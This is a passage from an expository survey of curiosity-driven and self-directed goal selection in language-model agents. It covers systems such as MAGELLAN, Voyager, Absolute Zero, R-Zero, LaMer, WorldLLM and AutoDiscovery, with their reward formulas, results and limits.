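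| Goal | Success rate before | Success rate after | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Stack two cups | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Lift a table that is bolted to the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot can already open the drawer and will never lift the table, so only stacking cups is worth more practice. If it picked goals at random, it would waste two thirds of its time. If it picked the goal it was worst at, it would spend all its time on the table. Picking goals with a success rate near one half would work here, but if guessing coin tosses were also a goal, the robot would keep practising that forever without improving.

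Agents that choose goals by learning progress may neglect a goal that is only out of reach for now. For example, a robot that cannot yet grip a cup makes no progress at stacking two cups. These agents therefore still pick some goals at random.

An agent can easily measure its progress on three goals, but language can express millions. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in Little-Zoo, a text game in which an agent picks things up and grows plants and animals. The goals all look alike, but most are impossible. For example, an agent cannot grow a lion in a scene without water, because it needs water to get plants. The agent had 25,000 goals, of which 80% were impossible and 0.1%, or about 25, involved growing a carnivore. An agent that chose at random would try each goal about 20 times in 500,000 attempts, too few to detect progress on each one separately.

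MAGELLAN uses a language model to predict the agent's chance of success at any goal, including goals it has never tried. The researchers train this predictor on recent successes and failures, and keep its earlier versions. The estimated progress on a goal g is then

progress(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

where C is the predicted chance of success. Taking the absolute value means that the agent also returns to goals it is starting to forget. It picks goals in proportion to their estimated progress, apart from a share of random choices that falls from 100% to 20% during training. Because the language model comes to represent similar goals in similar ways, growing one plant also raises the estimate for other plants.

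The agent reached a success rate of at least 90% on all four kinds of possible goal. No other method did so unless people had first sorted the goals into groups. An agent given these groups learned even faster, because the impossible goals were all in one group, which it could soon ignore. On new goals, MAGELLAN's predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average. A method that kept a separate record for each goal was off by 0.53, because it had no records for new goals and always predicted failure.

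The results are good evidence that a language model can help an agent find the few goals it can learn among thousands that it cannot. But the model was tiny by current standards, with 248 million parameters, and Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising the results to the real world. They also wrote the rules that generated every goal, so the agent selected goals without inventing any.

### Suggesting goals

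A language model can also supply the goals. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, had one make suggestions to a separate agent in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the building game Minecraft. Their method, ELLM, repeats these steps:

1. A program describes the agent's situation in words.
2. Codex, an early OpenAI model, reads the description and a list of verbs, and suggests goals such as chopping down a tree.
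3. The agent acts, and the program describes what it has just done.
4. Another language model turns this description c and each suggested goal g into lists of numbers, E(c) and E(g), and the agent gets a reward for their similarity:

r = E(c) · E(g) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖)

The agent gets no reward if the similarity is below a threshold, and it can earn a reward for each goal only once per game. With no reward from the game itself, the agent learned to unlock about 6 of Crafter's achievements per game. Agents that sought novelty, including one that used random network distillation, unlocked fewer than 3.

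One comparison agent was rewarded for every sensible goal on a list the researchers had written, and it unlocked 9 achievements. Another was rewarded for any new combination of verb and object, including drinking a tree, and it unlocked fewer than 3. The main difference between the two was whether senseless goals counted, so most of ELLM's advantage probably came from Codex's knowledge of what is sensible. About 65% of Codex's suggestions were sensible and achievable, but it never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, so the ELLM agent got no reward for learning to make one.

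*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to choose and perform tasks in Minecraft, without a separate learner or rewards. GPT-4 proposes a task based on the agent's surroundings, its inventory and its past successes and failures, then writes a program to carry it out. A second copy of GPT-4 checks whether the program worked, and successful programs go into a library for later use. GPT-4's weights never change, so everything the agent learns is in its library and its record of past tasks.

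Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents in the study. When Wang and colleagues chose tasks at random instead of letting GPT-4 choose them, the number of items fell by 93%. Removing the check on whether a task had succeeded reduced it by 73%. Voyager also did worse with a sequence of tasks written by a person than with GPT-4's. GPT-4 sometimes proposed impossible tasks, such as making a copper sword, which did not exist in the game.

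Voyager and ELLM get their goals from a language model's knowledge of the world. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) describes LMA3, an agent that gets most of its goals from its own behaviour. It begins by acting at random in a simulated kitchen. After each 25-step episode, ChatGPT processes a log of events and describes up to ten things the agent achieved, such as slicing a yellow potato. The agent saves each description as a goal it can pursue later, along with the shortest sequence of actions it has found for achieving it. After 4,000 episodes, ChatGPT also begins to combine known goals into larger ones, such as serving a fried potato and a roasted apple on a dining chair.

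In 10,000 episodes, LMA3 collected about 9,000 different descriptions, although some probably described the same achievement in different words. One was "waste food", which an engineer would be unlikely to list as a goal. The researchers had written 69 goals that they did not show to the agent, and its saved actions achieved 98% of them.

Combining goals added little variety, because ChatGPT kept suggesting recipes. The variety of goals rose more, and stayed higher, when the researchers replaced 11 simple examples in ChatGPT's instructions with more abstract ones.

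ChatGPT also decided whether LMA3 had reached each goal. Compared with human judgements of 100 episodes, it missed 9% of real successes and counted 9% of failures as successes. At these error rates, most of the reported successes on a hard goal could be false. If the agent succeeded in 2 of 100 attempts, ChatGPT would probably recognise both, but would also count about 9 of the failures as successes.

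### Judging what is interesting

Learning progress does not indicate whether a skill is worth having. A robot could learn to put a cup one centimetre from the edge of a table, then two, then three, and make progress every time. *OMNI* (2023) treats this as a key obstacle for agents meant to keep learning, because nobody has a formula for what is interesting. It asks a language model which of the tasks an agent could learn are also interesting, on the theory that the model has absorbed people's sense of this from their writing.

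In a later version, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), the model also writes new tasks, each with the code for a simulated world to practise in. Before a task is added to the archive, a model compares it with the most similar tasks there and judges whether it is interestingly new. The paper likens this to a researcher who reads part of the literature, has an idea and checks whether anyone has had it before. The check helps because the archive is too long for the model to read in full when it writes a task, and because judging an idea is often easier than coming up with a good one.

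*Motif* (2023) turns a language model's judgements into a reward for an agent playing NetHack, a dungeon game that describes events in short messages. Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, compared pairs of these messages and picked the better one. For example, it preferred a message about finding a staircase to "It's solid stone", because stairs usually mean progress. The researchers trained a network to rate the messages Llama preferred more highly, and used the ratings as a reward. An agent trained only on this reward got a higher game score than an agent trained on the game score itself.

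The paper calls this reward intrinsic because the game does not provide it. But the method is closer to RLHF, with Llama in place of the human judges, since Llama's preferences do not measure the agent's learning or its control over the game.

*SENSEI* (2025) combines such judgements with a measure of the agent's uncertainty. A model that can read images compares pictures of the environment by how interesting they are, and the researchers train a reward function on its choices. The agent's world model learns to predict this reward, so the agent can estimate how interesting an imagined situation would be. The agent tries to reach interesting situations and then explores from them towards situations where its world model is most uncertain. In two environments, SENSEI collected more task reward while exploring than Plan2Explore, a leading method that seeks out uncertainty without judging interest.

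### Models that write their own training tasks

The agents described so far act in a game or a simulated world, but a language model can also write its own problems and train on them. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both proposes and solves problems about short Python programs. To solve a problem, the model may have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. The system runs the code to check each answer. The researchers provided only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

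The model gets a reward for each problem it solves. It also gets one for proposing a problem, which depends on s, its success rate over several attempts:

r = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and r = 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, train two copies of a model instead, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Challenger's reward is highest when the Solver succeeds half the time:

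r = 1 − 2|p − ½|

Here p is the Solver's estimated success rate. The table compares the two rewards.

| Success rate | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both rewards are zero for problems that the solver always or never solves, since it would learn little from them. Absolute Zero also needs the exception for s = 0 because impossible problems would otherwise earn the highest reward.

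Zhao and colleagues describe their model as proposing tasks that maximise its learning progress, but the reward measures only how hard a problem currently is. Suppose the model writes a program that does a very long calculation and returns 1 if the result is odd and 0 if it is even. A solver that can only guess will be right about half the time, so the model would keep receiving a reward of about 0.5 for such problems even though the solver never gets better at them. This is the noisy-TV problem again, and rewarding actual improvement would avoid it.

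A further difficulty for R-Zero is that it has no program to check the answers. The Solver answers each question ten times, the most common answer counts as correct, and p is the share of answers that match it. An ambiguous question that splits the answers evenly earns the full reward, while a question that the Solver gets wrong in the same way ten times counts as mastered. The Solver trains only on questions where three to seven of the ten answers agree, which removes some of the bad questions.

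### Gains, plateaus and collapse

Language models improve when trained on problems they write themselves, at least for a while. Absolute Zero raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on standard programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. The gain grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. However, Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2 points from Absolute Zero, compared with 4.5 from a method that used human-written problems.

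The R-Zero results include a useful control in which an untrained Challenger wrote the questions. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics tests.

| Model | Before training | Untrained Challenger | Trained Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |

Rewarding the Challenger for well-judged questions accounts for about two thirds of the smaller model's gain but only about a third of the larger model's. Most of the larger model's gain therefore comes from practising on self-written questions of any kind.

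Absolute Zero's 3-billion-parameter model seemed to stop improving on the kinds of problem it trained on, while the larger models kept improving. In R-Zero, models of every size eventually got worse. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round of training, and the 4-billion-parameter model peaked after three.

One reason is that the answers became less reliable as the questions got harder. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, the Solver's most common answer was right for 79% of questions after the first round but only 63% after the third. *AERO* (2026) reports that choosing the most common answer was right only 35% of the time by the last of five rounds, though a different way of choosing the answer stayed more accurate.

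Wrong answers cannot fully explain the decline, however. In another check by Huang and colleagues, the smallest model began to decline when about 71% of its answers were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%. They suspect that a model trained only on its own output also loses variety. Two later papers support this. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes questions that differ in wording but need the same reasoning, and a Challenger that returns to old types of question in later rounds. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that the questions stop becoming more varied early in training, at about the time the solver stops improving, and that the usual measures of variety in wording do not detect this.

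Researchers have tried several remedies. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds a little human help. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) leaves the question-writer untrained but still takes its answers from the solver, so those answers may still be unreliable. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a third model as a judge, so the method can also cover tasks with no checkable answer. Those tasks are harder still, according to *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026), because without a measure of success the question-writer has no signal of which tasks are difficult for the solver, and it tends to produce familiar kinds of task.

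*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) surveys the field and concludes that self-improving systems normally collapse unless their training data are filtered and their reward depends on an external check. Absolute Zero meets both conditions by running code in Python to filter out invalid tasks and check the model's answers. When a child stacks blocks, gravity provides the external check.

### Is a model's interest borrowed?

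If OMNI's theory is right, an agent that follows a language model's judgement indirectly follows people's interests. The Motif agent heads for staircases because Llama was trained on people's writing about dungeon games, in which stairs lead to other levels. A sceptic could conclude that such an agent has no interests of its own and only imitates those of the people whose writing trained the model.

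Colas and colleagues, who built LMA3, accept that its goals come from human culture but do not see this as a defect, because most of the goals people care about also come from others. People clap to encourage a performer, try to finish college and learn the piano because they live among people who do these things. The researchers use ChatGPT as a crude substitute for growing up among people, and argue that an agent learning in isolation could not be expected to discover goals that people care about.

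This is a good reply to the argument from origins. Someone who takes up the cello because a parent played it can still be truly interested in the cello. If interests learned from others didn't count as our own, few adults would have any.

But people also test the interests they pick up from others. A child who starts the piano because her friends play finds out whether she enjoys it, and may give it up for football. In Motif, Llama's preferences are fixed before the agent starts to play, so nothing the agent learns about staircases can change its reward for finding one. MAGELLAN's agent is more like the child, because it moves on from a goal when it stops improving at it, regardless of what anyone has written about that goal. If an agent took suggestions from a language model and kept or dropped them based on its own experience, its interests would be more its own than those of either agent.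 OMNI and SENSEI partly do this by combining a model's judgement with learning progress or uncertainty.

Infants explore soon after birth, before they learn from anyone, so people have an early basis for their sense of what is interesting. A language model has no such basis, but an engineer can reward an agent for learning progress, much as evolution may have given infants an inclination to explore.

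A language model that judges what is interesting may undervalue ideas nobody has had yet, because it learned from what people already found interesting. This is a practical problem whether or not the borrowed interest counts as the agent's own. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* warns that models which write their own tasks neglect patterns that are rare in their training text but demand a lot of thought. People have similar blind spots, but their tastes vary more than those of copies of one model.

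Language models may not reproduce people's interests accurately. Molinaro and colleagues point out that researchers had used models to judge what is interesting without comparing the models' choices of goal with people's, and most models in the potion game chose goals very differently from people. If the match is poor, the objection that the models' interests are borrowed from people would be weaker, but there would also be much less reason to use a language model as the judge.

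### What people still decide

Wang and colleagues describe Voyager as exploring without human intervention, but they wrote its overall aim, to "discover as many diverse things as possible". *VoyagerVision* (2025), which builds on Voyager, notes that Voyager's instructions for choosing tasks also focus on collecting resources, from wood up to diamond. People made similar decisions for each of the other systems.

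| System | What it chooses | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| MAGELLAN | Which goal to practise | All the goals and the test of success |
| ELLM | Which goals to suggest | The verbs, the program that describes events and the similarity threshold |
| Voyager | The next task and the program for it | The overall aim and the focus on resources |
| LMA3 | Which achievements to turn into goals, and how to combine them | The kitchen and the examples in ChatGPT's instructions |
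| Absolute Zero | Python problems | The three types of problem and the preferred difficulty |
| R-Zero | Mathematics questions | The subject and the preferred difficulty |

The range of goals varies widely. MAGELLAN's agent selects from a fixed list, while LMA3 can adopt almost any goal that ChatGPT can describe and that is possible in a kitchen. R-Zero is narrower than its description as training from "zero data" suggests, because its Challenger is prompted to act as an expert who sets competition problems and to write ones that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve.

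None of these systems can change the rule by which it chooses goals. Absolute Zero's model can write a new kind of program, but it cannot switch from programming to an unrelated subject. People can make such changes, although evolution and upbringing presumably limit which ones appeal to them.

The same division of labour is common in AI research. Amayuelas and colleagues divide science into finding answers to given questions and coming up with good questions, and argue that developers of language-model agents have concentrated on finding answers. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude in November 2026 solved a problem that Bernhard Riemann had posed in 1859. In Epoch AI's test, people told the models what kind of training method to invent. Even WorldLLM and AutoDiscovery, which use a model's own predictions to decide what to investigate, work within a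 game or a dataset that people supply.

Schmidhuber's PowerPlay framework, which Amayuelas and colleagues cite as a precursor to these systems, already had an agent invent its own problems as it learned. Developers have a reason to concentrate on answering questions instead, because no program can yet check whether a question was worth asking in the way it can check a proof.

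## Learning from the environment while acting

Absolute Zero's model writes its own problems, but it learns from them only during training. Someone exploring an unfamiliar house learns as they go, using what one switch does to decide which to try next. Amayuelas and colleagues argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that current language-model agents do not explore this way. An agent may try many things because it picks its words at random, follows several lines of reasoning or looks up documents, but the model's weights don't change in response to what it finds. They call this exploring stochastically rather than curiously.

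### Five conditions for a curious agent

The paper's definition of a curious agent, mentioned in the introduction, comes from research on artificial curiosity, including that of Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the paper's authors. The table gives the paper's conditions and proposed tests.

| Condition | What the agent must do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions, not only what it will write itself | Ask for a prediction before each action and compare it with what happens |
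| Update from interaction | Improve its predictions during the episode because of what it observes | Check whether it predicts new cases better than a copy that did not see the same observations |
| Act to learn | Choose actions partly for how much they are likely to improve its predictions | Offer actions of similar value for the task. The agent should prefer the more informative one, but only while its intrinsic reward is switched on |
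| Retain the improvement | Keep what it has learned after the context is gone | Clear the context but not the agent's stored notes or other records. Its predictions should stay accurate until those are cleared too |
| Choose what to investigate | Come up with its own questions | None proposed |

Only open-ended curious agents have to meet the last condition.

Their example is an agent studying a new material. A stochastic explorer writes a variety of hypotheses, tests them in no particular order and adds the failures to its context. A curious explorer works out what each hypothesis predicts, runs the experiment that would best distinguish between the hypotheses, and uses the result to choose the next experiment. Suppose it has three explanations of why the material conducts electricity. If all three predict that heating will improve conduction, but only one predicts that water will stop it,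 the agent should wet the material rather than heat it, because heating would not help it choose between the explanations.

By this standard, Dai and colleagues' perplexity bonus does not measure curiosity, because it depends on the probability the model assigns to its own text. Voyager does not meet the standard either. Its library of programs grows as it plays, but it does not choose tasks in order to learn how Minecraft works.

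The case that ordinary agents lack curiosity is weaker. Amayuelas and colleagues say only that curiosity "has not been demonstrated" in systems whose workings cannot be inferred from their design, which include large language models. They propose tests to examine these systems from the outside, but the test for acting to learn requires switching off an intrinsic reward that may be impossible to find. They also cite Engländer and colleagues' experiment with planted solutions as evidence that agents do not improve their predictions. That experiment measured whether agents used a file, not what they predicted.

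### Is every condition necessary?

People with transient global amnesia suddenly lose the ability to form lasting memories, usually for several hours. The *Guideline "Transient Global Amnesia (TGA)" of the German Society of Neurology* states that they retain new information for only 30 to 180 seconds. *Forgetting the Unforgettable* describes how they keep asking questions such as "What time is it?" and "How did I get here?", although their language and reasoning are intact. They seem to want to know the answers even though they would fail the test of retention.

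Suppose a calm patient spends two minutes trying the catches on a puzzle box one at a time, pausing over each that moves. The patient is curious during those two minutes, even if they forget the box an hour later. The example uses a calm patient because the guideline describes these patients as perplexed and troubled, so one could object that they are anxious rather than curious.

Memory affects how people explore. Most people look longer at parts of a scene that have changed since they last saw it, but people with amnesia do not, according to *The intersection between the oculomotor and hippocampal memory systems*. *Age-related impairments in active learning and strategic visual exploration* describes looking back at things one has just seen as a learning strategy, and people do this less after damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for forming memories. These findings suggest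 that people need memory to explore well, not that they need it to be curious. Psychologists define curiosity as a motivation to seek information that has no direct use, according to *When familiarity not novelty motivates information-seeking behaviour*. This definition does not require people to remember the information. Better memory seems to be an effect of curiosity. *How Curiosity Enhances Hippocampus-Dependent Memory* reports that people who are waiting for an answer they are curious about remember even unrelated faces better.

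Requiring the agent's predictions to improve has a similar problem, because a student who spends an evening on a physics paper and understands none of it may still be intensely curious. Requiring those predictions to be about the environment suits a coding agent better than a mathematician who wonders whether a conjecture is true.

Of the conditions for curiosity, acting to learn is the hardest to give up, but it is not sufficient. The diner in the introduction acts to learn, but only for the sake of later dinners. An experimenter can rule out the diner by comparing actions of similar value for the task, but only if the later dinners count as part of the task.

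Amayuelas and colleagues describe their category as computational, so they could reply that they are specifying a kind of machine rather than analysing the everyday word. Their list is a sensible specification for an agent that gets better at investigating, but too strict as a definition of wanting to know.

### Does learning in context count?

The best reply to their claim is that a language model does update its predictions as it reads. If the context shows 18 heads in 20 coin flips, a good model will assign heads a higher probability than tails on the next flip, although its weights have not changed. Some researchers describe in-context learning as a form of Bayesian inference, in which the model uses evidence in its context to choose between possibilities it learned in pretraining.

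Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this could satisfy the conditions on predicting and updating. But they argue that the model still chooses its actions to serve the task, and loses what it has learned when the context is gone. They add that prompting or sampling differently can't solve either problem.

An agent can easily retain what it learns by keeping notes, as in the standard setup for ARC-AGI-3. Amayuelas and colleagues should accept this solution, because they count WorldLLM, which has fixed weights, as meeting their first four conditions. Fixed weights therefore do not stop an agent from being curious. Any learning program consists of fixed instructions that act on a changing memory, and a model that keeps notes fits that description.

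GPT-6 Astra's play in ARC-AGI-3 is also good evidence that some current agents improve their predictions. It tested and corrected its own programs for predicting each game, so it would probably pass the tests for predicting and updating. It would probably also pass the test for retention if it could keep the programs.

The objection about how the model chooses its actions is stronger. Astra had a game to win, so its efficient exploration does not show that it would choose an informative action for any other reason. Instructing the agent to run the most informative experiment would not answer the objection either, because it would then be exploring on request.

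### Training a model to use its failures

A model can nevertheless learn to explore in context without any reward for curiosity. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, used meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. Their method, LaMer, gives the agent up to three attempts at each task, always from the same starting position. After a failure, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. The value of an action in the first attempt is

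G = g₁ + γg₂ + γ²g₃

where g₁ is the reward still to come in that attempt, g₂ and g₃ are the rewards from the next two, and γ is usually 0.6. If the agent fails at first but then succeeds for a reward of 1, its actions in the failed attempt are worth 0.6. Ordinary training treats each attempt separately, so they would be worth nothing.

The researchers trained the small model Qwen3-4B on Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Minesweeper and a simulated online shop. The table shows the share of tasks solved within one, two or three attempts with LaMer and with GiGPO, the best of the ordinary training methods they tried.

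| Task | Training | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | GiGPO | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| Minesweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Online shop | GiGPO | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Online shop | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

In Minesweeper and the shop, LaMer's agent did worse than the other agent at first but much better by the third attempt, giving up some early success to explore. The comparison favours LaMer somewhat, because the other agent had trained to succeed on a single attempt. But LaMer's agent also did better on two kinds of household task that neither had trained on, succeeding 81.0% of the time against 58.1% on one and 50.2% against 36.0% on the other.

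Keeping the reflections helped more than keeping the full record of moves. In Minesweeper, agents that kept only their reflections solved 80.5% of games within three attempts, compared with 69.5% for agents that kept only the record. Training took about twice as long as usual because the attempts had to run one after another.

Jiang and colleagues rewarded only success, so their results are evidence of skill at exploring. The agent had good reason to explore early because it had more attempts to come. A test of its tendency to explore would have to remove that reason, for example by telling the agent that the current attempt is its last.

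### A frozen model as a source of curiosity rewards

Measuring learning progress in a large world model takes a lot of compute, so Elmoznino and colleagues asked whether a model that learns in context could measure it instead.

1. They train a sequence model to predict what happens next in many environments of the same kind, each with its own hidden rules θ.
2. They freeze its weights.
3. A separate agent acts in a new environment, and the frozen model reads the record of what happened.
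4. A program calculates the agent's reward from the frozen model's predictions, for example by comparing predictions made with and without a particular observation.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the agent on this reward alone.

The ideal reward would be information gain about θ. Surprise is easier to calculate but, as mentioned earlier, it also includes noise. In symbols, if s is the next observation, h is the history so far and ρ is the frozen model's probability, then

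E[−log ρ(s | h)] = I(s; θ | h) + H(s | h, θ)

The left side is average surprise, I is the expected information gain, and H is the noise that would remain if the agent knew all the rules. The equation assumes that the frozen model predicts exactly as an ideal Bayesian reasoner would.

Elmoznino and colleagues propose rewarding an observation for how much it improves the predictions of everything that comes later:

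r = Σ [log ρ(later observation | history) − log ρ(later observation | history without s)]

In general, this reward still differs from information gain. It is too low because later observations would have taught the agent some of the same things, although this error shrinks in longer episodes. It is also too high when one situation leads to the next. For example, a robot that knows every room of a building still has to see which room it is in to predict what it will see next, so it earns a reward for looking even though it learns nothing about the building.

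A better formula cannot fully solve the problem. The researchers prove that no reward calculated from a finite number of the frozen model's predictions has an average equal to the information gain in every environment. The theorem covers partly random environments in which the next state depends on the current one.

Two bags of coins illustrate the idea behind the proof. Every coin in one bag is fair. In the other, half the coins always land heads and half always land tails. The predicted chance of heads on the first toss is 0.5 for a coin from either bag, but the toss gives no information about a coin from the first bag and 1 bit about a coin from the second. Predictions about two tosses would distinguish these bags, since the chance of two heads in a row is 1/4 for the first and 1/2 for the second. But for any fixed number of tosses, one could fill two other bags that match on every prediction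 about that many tosses and still differ in information gain.

The theorem rules out a reward that is exactly right everywhere, but a reward can be slightly wrong and still useful. The researchers also have a positive result for environments in which actions do not change the state, so that each action works like a separate experiment. There, their reward never exceeds information gain on average, and approaches it as episodes get longer. The frozen model can also measure learning progress in these environments, by predicting the same result again as if the agent had repeated the action. On average,

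proposed reward ≤ information gain ≤ learning progress

For the first toss of the coin of unknown bias described earlier, the proposed reward averages 0.32 bits if one more toss follows and 0.41 bits if two more follow. For the same toss, the information gain is 0.53 bits and learning progress is 0.71.

Elmoznino and colleagues tested these rewards on three tasks of this kind: estimating an unknown function from measurements, guessing the secret colour code in Mastermind, and working out how potions change stones in a game called Alchemy. Without noise, agents rewarded for surprise did well in both games. The researchers then added noise to Mastermind by picking one colour per game and replacing any peg of that colour with a random one before scoring the guess. Agents rewarded for surprise then did worse than agents that acted at random, while those trained on the other two rewards still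 did well. The same happened in function estimation, where some areas gave much noisier measurements than others. Agents rewarded for surprise went to the noisy areas, while the other two rewards worked as well on this task as training directly on the final test score.

The results are good evidence that a frozen model can supply a curiosity reward for choosing experiments. But the frozen models were small networks trained separately for each task, and the researchers note that general language models are often poorly calibrated. Coding agents also change the state of their environment when they act. For example, a command that deletes a file will give a different result the second time. The results therefore do not apply to most of what such agents do.

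### Hypotheses written in words

*WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose knowledge of its environment consists of written hypotheses. The environment is a text game in which plants need water to grow, small herbivores need a grown plant, and big herbivores need two. The system has three parts and runs for 400 rounds.

1. The Experimenter, a small network, plays the game and collects 150 observations.
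2. The Scientist, a language model, reads them and suggests revisions to the current hypotheses.
3. The Statistician, a copy of the same language model, reads each version of the hypotheses and estimates how probable they make the observations. The system keeps a revision that makes them more probable, and sometimes one that makes them slightly less so, which helps it avoid getting stuck.
4. The Experimenter trains on an intrinsic reward based on the Statistician's predictions.

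The researchers compared several ways to choose the Experimenter's actions. The table shows how often the Statistician's final top three predictions included the correct result.

| How the Experimenter acted | Growing a plant | Growing a small herbivore | Growing a big herbivore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hypotheses given | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| At random | 18% | 0% | 4% |
| For prediction error | 74% | 2% | 29% |
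| For learning progress on each observation | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| For learning progress on each type of event | 40% | 2% | 8% |
| Collecting the same mix of events as the test | 94% | 25% | 46% |

Curiosity helped, but prediction error worked better as a reward than learning progress, even though learning progress is better in theory. Learning progress was measured on single observations, which made it so noisy that the agent spent most of its time just moving around. The game also suited prediction error in two ways. Nothing in it was random, so the agent could not get stuck watching events it could never learn to predict, which is known as the noisy television problem. The more complex events also had longer descriptions, which are harder to predict, so the reward happened to lead the agent towards them. Levy and colleagues do not expect this to hold in more complicated environments.

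A copy of the language model fine-tuned on the Experimenter's observations predicted every type of event correctly in the original game. The researchers had expected written hypotheses to work better than fine-tuning when the environment changed. But when they reworded the game's descriptions, the fine-tuned copy still correctly predicted big herbivores growing 67% of the time, while the versions with hypotheses never predicted any growth correctly. Many of the hypotheses were lists of examples instead of general rules. The language model was Phi-3-mini, which is small and old, and a current model would probably write better hypotheses.

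Amayuelas and colleagues count WorldLLM as meeting their first four conditions, along with SENSEI, which learns its world model in its weights. WorldLLM as a whole is curious by their definition, but its language model only explains the new observations that another network seeks out. That network receives a symbolic description of the game and was trained on 3,600 observations per round, or 1.44 million in total.

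### Surprise as a guide to research

A scientific dataset is a less artificial environment. In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) gave datasets from fields such as biology and economics to a system based on GPT-4o, without a research question. The system proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs a program to test it, and gets a reward if the result changes the model's estimate of how likely the hypothesis is to be true.

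The system measures the model's belief by prompting it to judge whether the hypothesis is true, n times before it is given the test result and n times after. If k of the first n answers are "true", its initial belief is (1 + k) / (2 + n). If k′ of the later n answers are "true", its new belief is (1 + k + k′) / (2 + 2n). For example, if the model answers "true" 8 times out of 10 before the test and once out of 10 after it, its belief falls from 0.75 to 0.45, which counts as a surprise because it crosses 0.5. With three "true" answers afterwards, its belief would fall only to 0.55, which would not count.

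Each new hypothesis builds on earlier ones, so the search forms a tree. The system tends to extend branches that have produced many surprises, but it adds a bonus for branches it has rarely visited, much like the count bonuses given to agents in video games. With 500 hypotheses per dataset, it found 5–29% more surprises than other search methods, and it did best on 17 of 21 datasets.

The researchers also asked people with graduate degrees in science and technology to judge the findings. They agreed that 67% of the findings AutoDiscovery had flagged as surprising were surprising. When the researchers instead rewarded the system for hypotheses that GPT-4o rated as surprising, interesting or useful, the figure was between 11% and 21%. Shifts in GPT-4o's beliefs therefore predicted what would surprise people much better than its direct ratings did. However, people rated the findings about equally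 interesting and useful whichever reward the system had used.

AutoDiscovery had a serious flaw: it measured the model's initial belief about each hypothesis without showing it any earlier findings. If the system discovered that richer families in a dataset had fewer children, it could later count the finding that poorer families had more as equally surprising. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) corrected this by giving the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its belief, which reduced the number of surprises by about 37%.

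Using the corrected surprise as the reward led to more discoveries only when the researchers also made the system skip hypotheses that earlier findings already implied, prefer unfamiliar topics and remove duplicates. Together, these changes produced about 31% more findings that were still surprising in light of earlier ones. To investigate well, an agent therefore has to both update its beliefs and use them when choosing what to test. Amayuelas and colleagues consider AutoDiscovery the closest of the systems they discuss to choosing what to investigate, but its operators still supply the dataset.

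### Changing the weights during use

Some researchers now let an agent's weights change while it works. In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) train a model on the text of its current episode. An agent that gets stuck may train on its own repetitions, so the method gives less weight to phrases the model has already trained on. Success rates rose by up to 5 points. The gains came mainly on tasks the model could already do but tended to lose track of, so the method seems to preserve old abilities rather than teach new ones.

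An agent can make lasting improvements without changing its weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning in agents as updating the weights, the records stored outside them, or both. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later*, keep the weights fixed and store lessons from single steps. The agent can use a lesson immediately, but relies on it in later episodes only after more evidence supports it.

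In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches directly. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a series of related tasks in each of four environments, including a software project and a database. The model could learn from earlier tasks by keeping records of them in its context, by updating its weights with GRPO, or both. They scored it on each task before it learned from that task.

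| What the agent could change | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weights | 37.0% |
| Context | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

Using the context helped much more than updating the weights. Adding weight updates to the best context-management method improved results by only about 2 points. Adding them to another method improved results by 6.3 points, with gains in all 20 series of tasks.

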